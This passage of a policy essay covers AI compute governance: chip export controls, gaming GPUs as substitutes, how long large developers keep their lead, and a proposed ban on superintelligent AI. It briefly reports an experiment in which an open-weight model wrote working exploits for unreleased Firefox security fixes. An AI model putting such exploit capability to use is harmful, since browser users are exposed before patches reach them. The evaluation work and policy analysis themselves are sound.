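Control becomes difficult only when little computing is needed, whatever the type of chip. By the US measure of performance, the 98 H200s in the example equal about 230 RTX 5090s. A government could restrict sales of new gaming cards, since they depend on the same few chip factories as data-centre GPUs, but it could not easily find 230 among the cards people already own. Assembling them into a training computer would take some skill, because gaming cards have less memory than data-centre GPUs and lack their fast connections to one another, but this does not rule out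 training.

The supply of large computers remains concentrated for now. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

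### The lead that large computers keep

Even when a capability spreads, the owners of large computers may already have a better one. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which performance p depends on the money i spent on training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. As chips and algorithms improve, the same spending buys more performance. More people can then afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone can reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect). Large developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reproduce them later.

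The delay gives society time to prepare. Developers can test the new model for dangers, governments can act on the results, and defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable.

The lifetime formula for a specialised chip, L = T × log₂(s), also gives a rough estimate of that delay, where s is the leader's advantage in compute and T is the time efficiency takes to double. If efficiency triples every year, T is 0.63 years and a tenfold lead in compute lasts 2.1 years. If efficiency improves tenfold every year, the same lead lasts one year.

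The measured delays are shorter. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Zhipu (Z.ai) still released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. In hacking tests reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and about seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

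Distillation and published research probably explain part of the difference, since they let followers skip much of the leader's work. Companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, so total spending is a poor guide to the size of a training run. Whatever the cause, a tenfold advantage in compute seems to give a lead of months rather than years.

Other measurements give similar delays. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones across many kinds of task by an average of four months since January 2026. In another comparison, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Export controls may have contributed to that gap, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

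Whether a few months are enough depends on the danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, studied Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Developers could respond by delivering fixes faster. In biology, however, Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped design.

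The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so better programs added almost nothing. Chess is close to such a ceiling. The strongest programs gain little from more compute and draw most of their games against each other at long time controls, so the owner of a huge computer has only a small advantage over someone with a good PC.

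General AI has no obvious ceiling of this kind, and more compute continues to produce better models, so chess is a poor guide to how long the leaders will stay ahead. It may be a better guide to dangers that require only a fixed level of skill. For example, a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous even if a much better model exists elsewhere.

### Rules on research and conduct

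A law can also forbid a dangerous activity directly, regardless of the hardware involved. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to the magazine Reason. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Congress has not passed either proposal.

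A ban on AI systems with certain abilities does not become outdated when algorithms improve, because it applies whether a system took 10^26 operations to train or 10^20. But it is hard to define what the law forbids and to detect violations. Inspectors can count chips before a training run begins, but they can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and they may miss some even then.

A ban on dangerous AI systems and chip monitoring can support each other. The ban sets a standard that stays the same as AI becomes more efficient, and large data centres are easy to find and inspect. If a dangerous system needed only one gaming card, the ban would still apply, but the government would have to rely on whistleblowers, employers and online publishers to discover violations. A ban on null-move pruning, for example, would have had to reach hobbyists in their homes, because the technique became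 popular among programmers of microcomputers.

Restrictions on research, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty, face the same problem at an earlier stage. Pilz and colleagues mention moratoria on specific areas of research as a possible measure against intolerable dangers. They expect a voluntary pause to work only while few developers have the capability in question.

### Which policies survive

How well each policy works depends on how much compute dangerous AI will need:

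| Policy | Large training runs remain necessary | Requirements fall, but large developers stay ahead | One gaming GPU is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on accelerators | limit who can build dangerous models | delay rivals | have little effect |
| Fixed training-compute threshold | keeps working | misses older capabilities | fails |
| Monitoring of large data centres | finds dangerous runs | finds new capabilities first | helps slightly |
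| Protection of weights from theft or release | prevents most of the spread | delays the spread | fails once others can train their own models |
| Defences, such as faster security fixes and screening of DNA orders | add protection | become essential | may still limit some kinds of harm |
| Bans on dangerous systems | are enforceable | are enforceable against large developers | are very hard to enforce |

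The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the middle column best. Capabilities spread within months to open-weight models and within a year or two to gaming cards, while the newest ones still come from companies with very large computers. A government in this position could update its thresholds regularly, or define them by capability test results as well as by operations. It would also have to use the delay, because export controls that keep a capability from others for seven months achieve little if nobody repairs the weaknesses it exposes.

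A sign that the right-hand column was becoming true would be a developer matching recent leading models with one trained from scratch on a few GPUs, without using a larger model's weights or outputs. Data-centre inspectors would not find such a project, so governments would probably learn of it from a publication or from the model's use.
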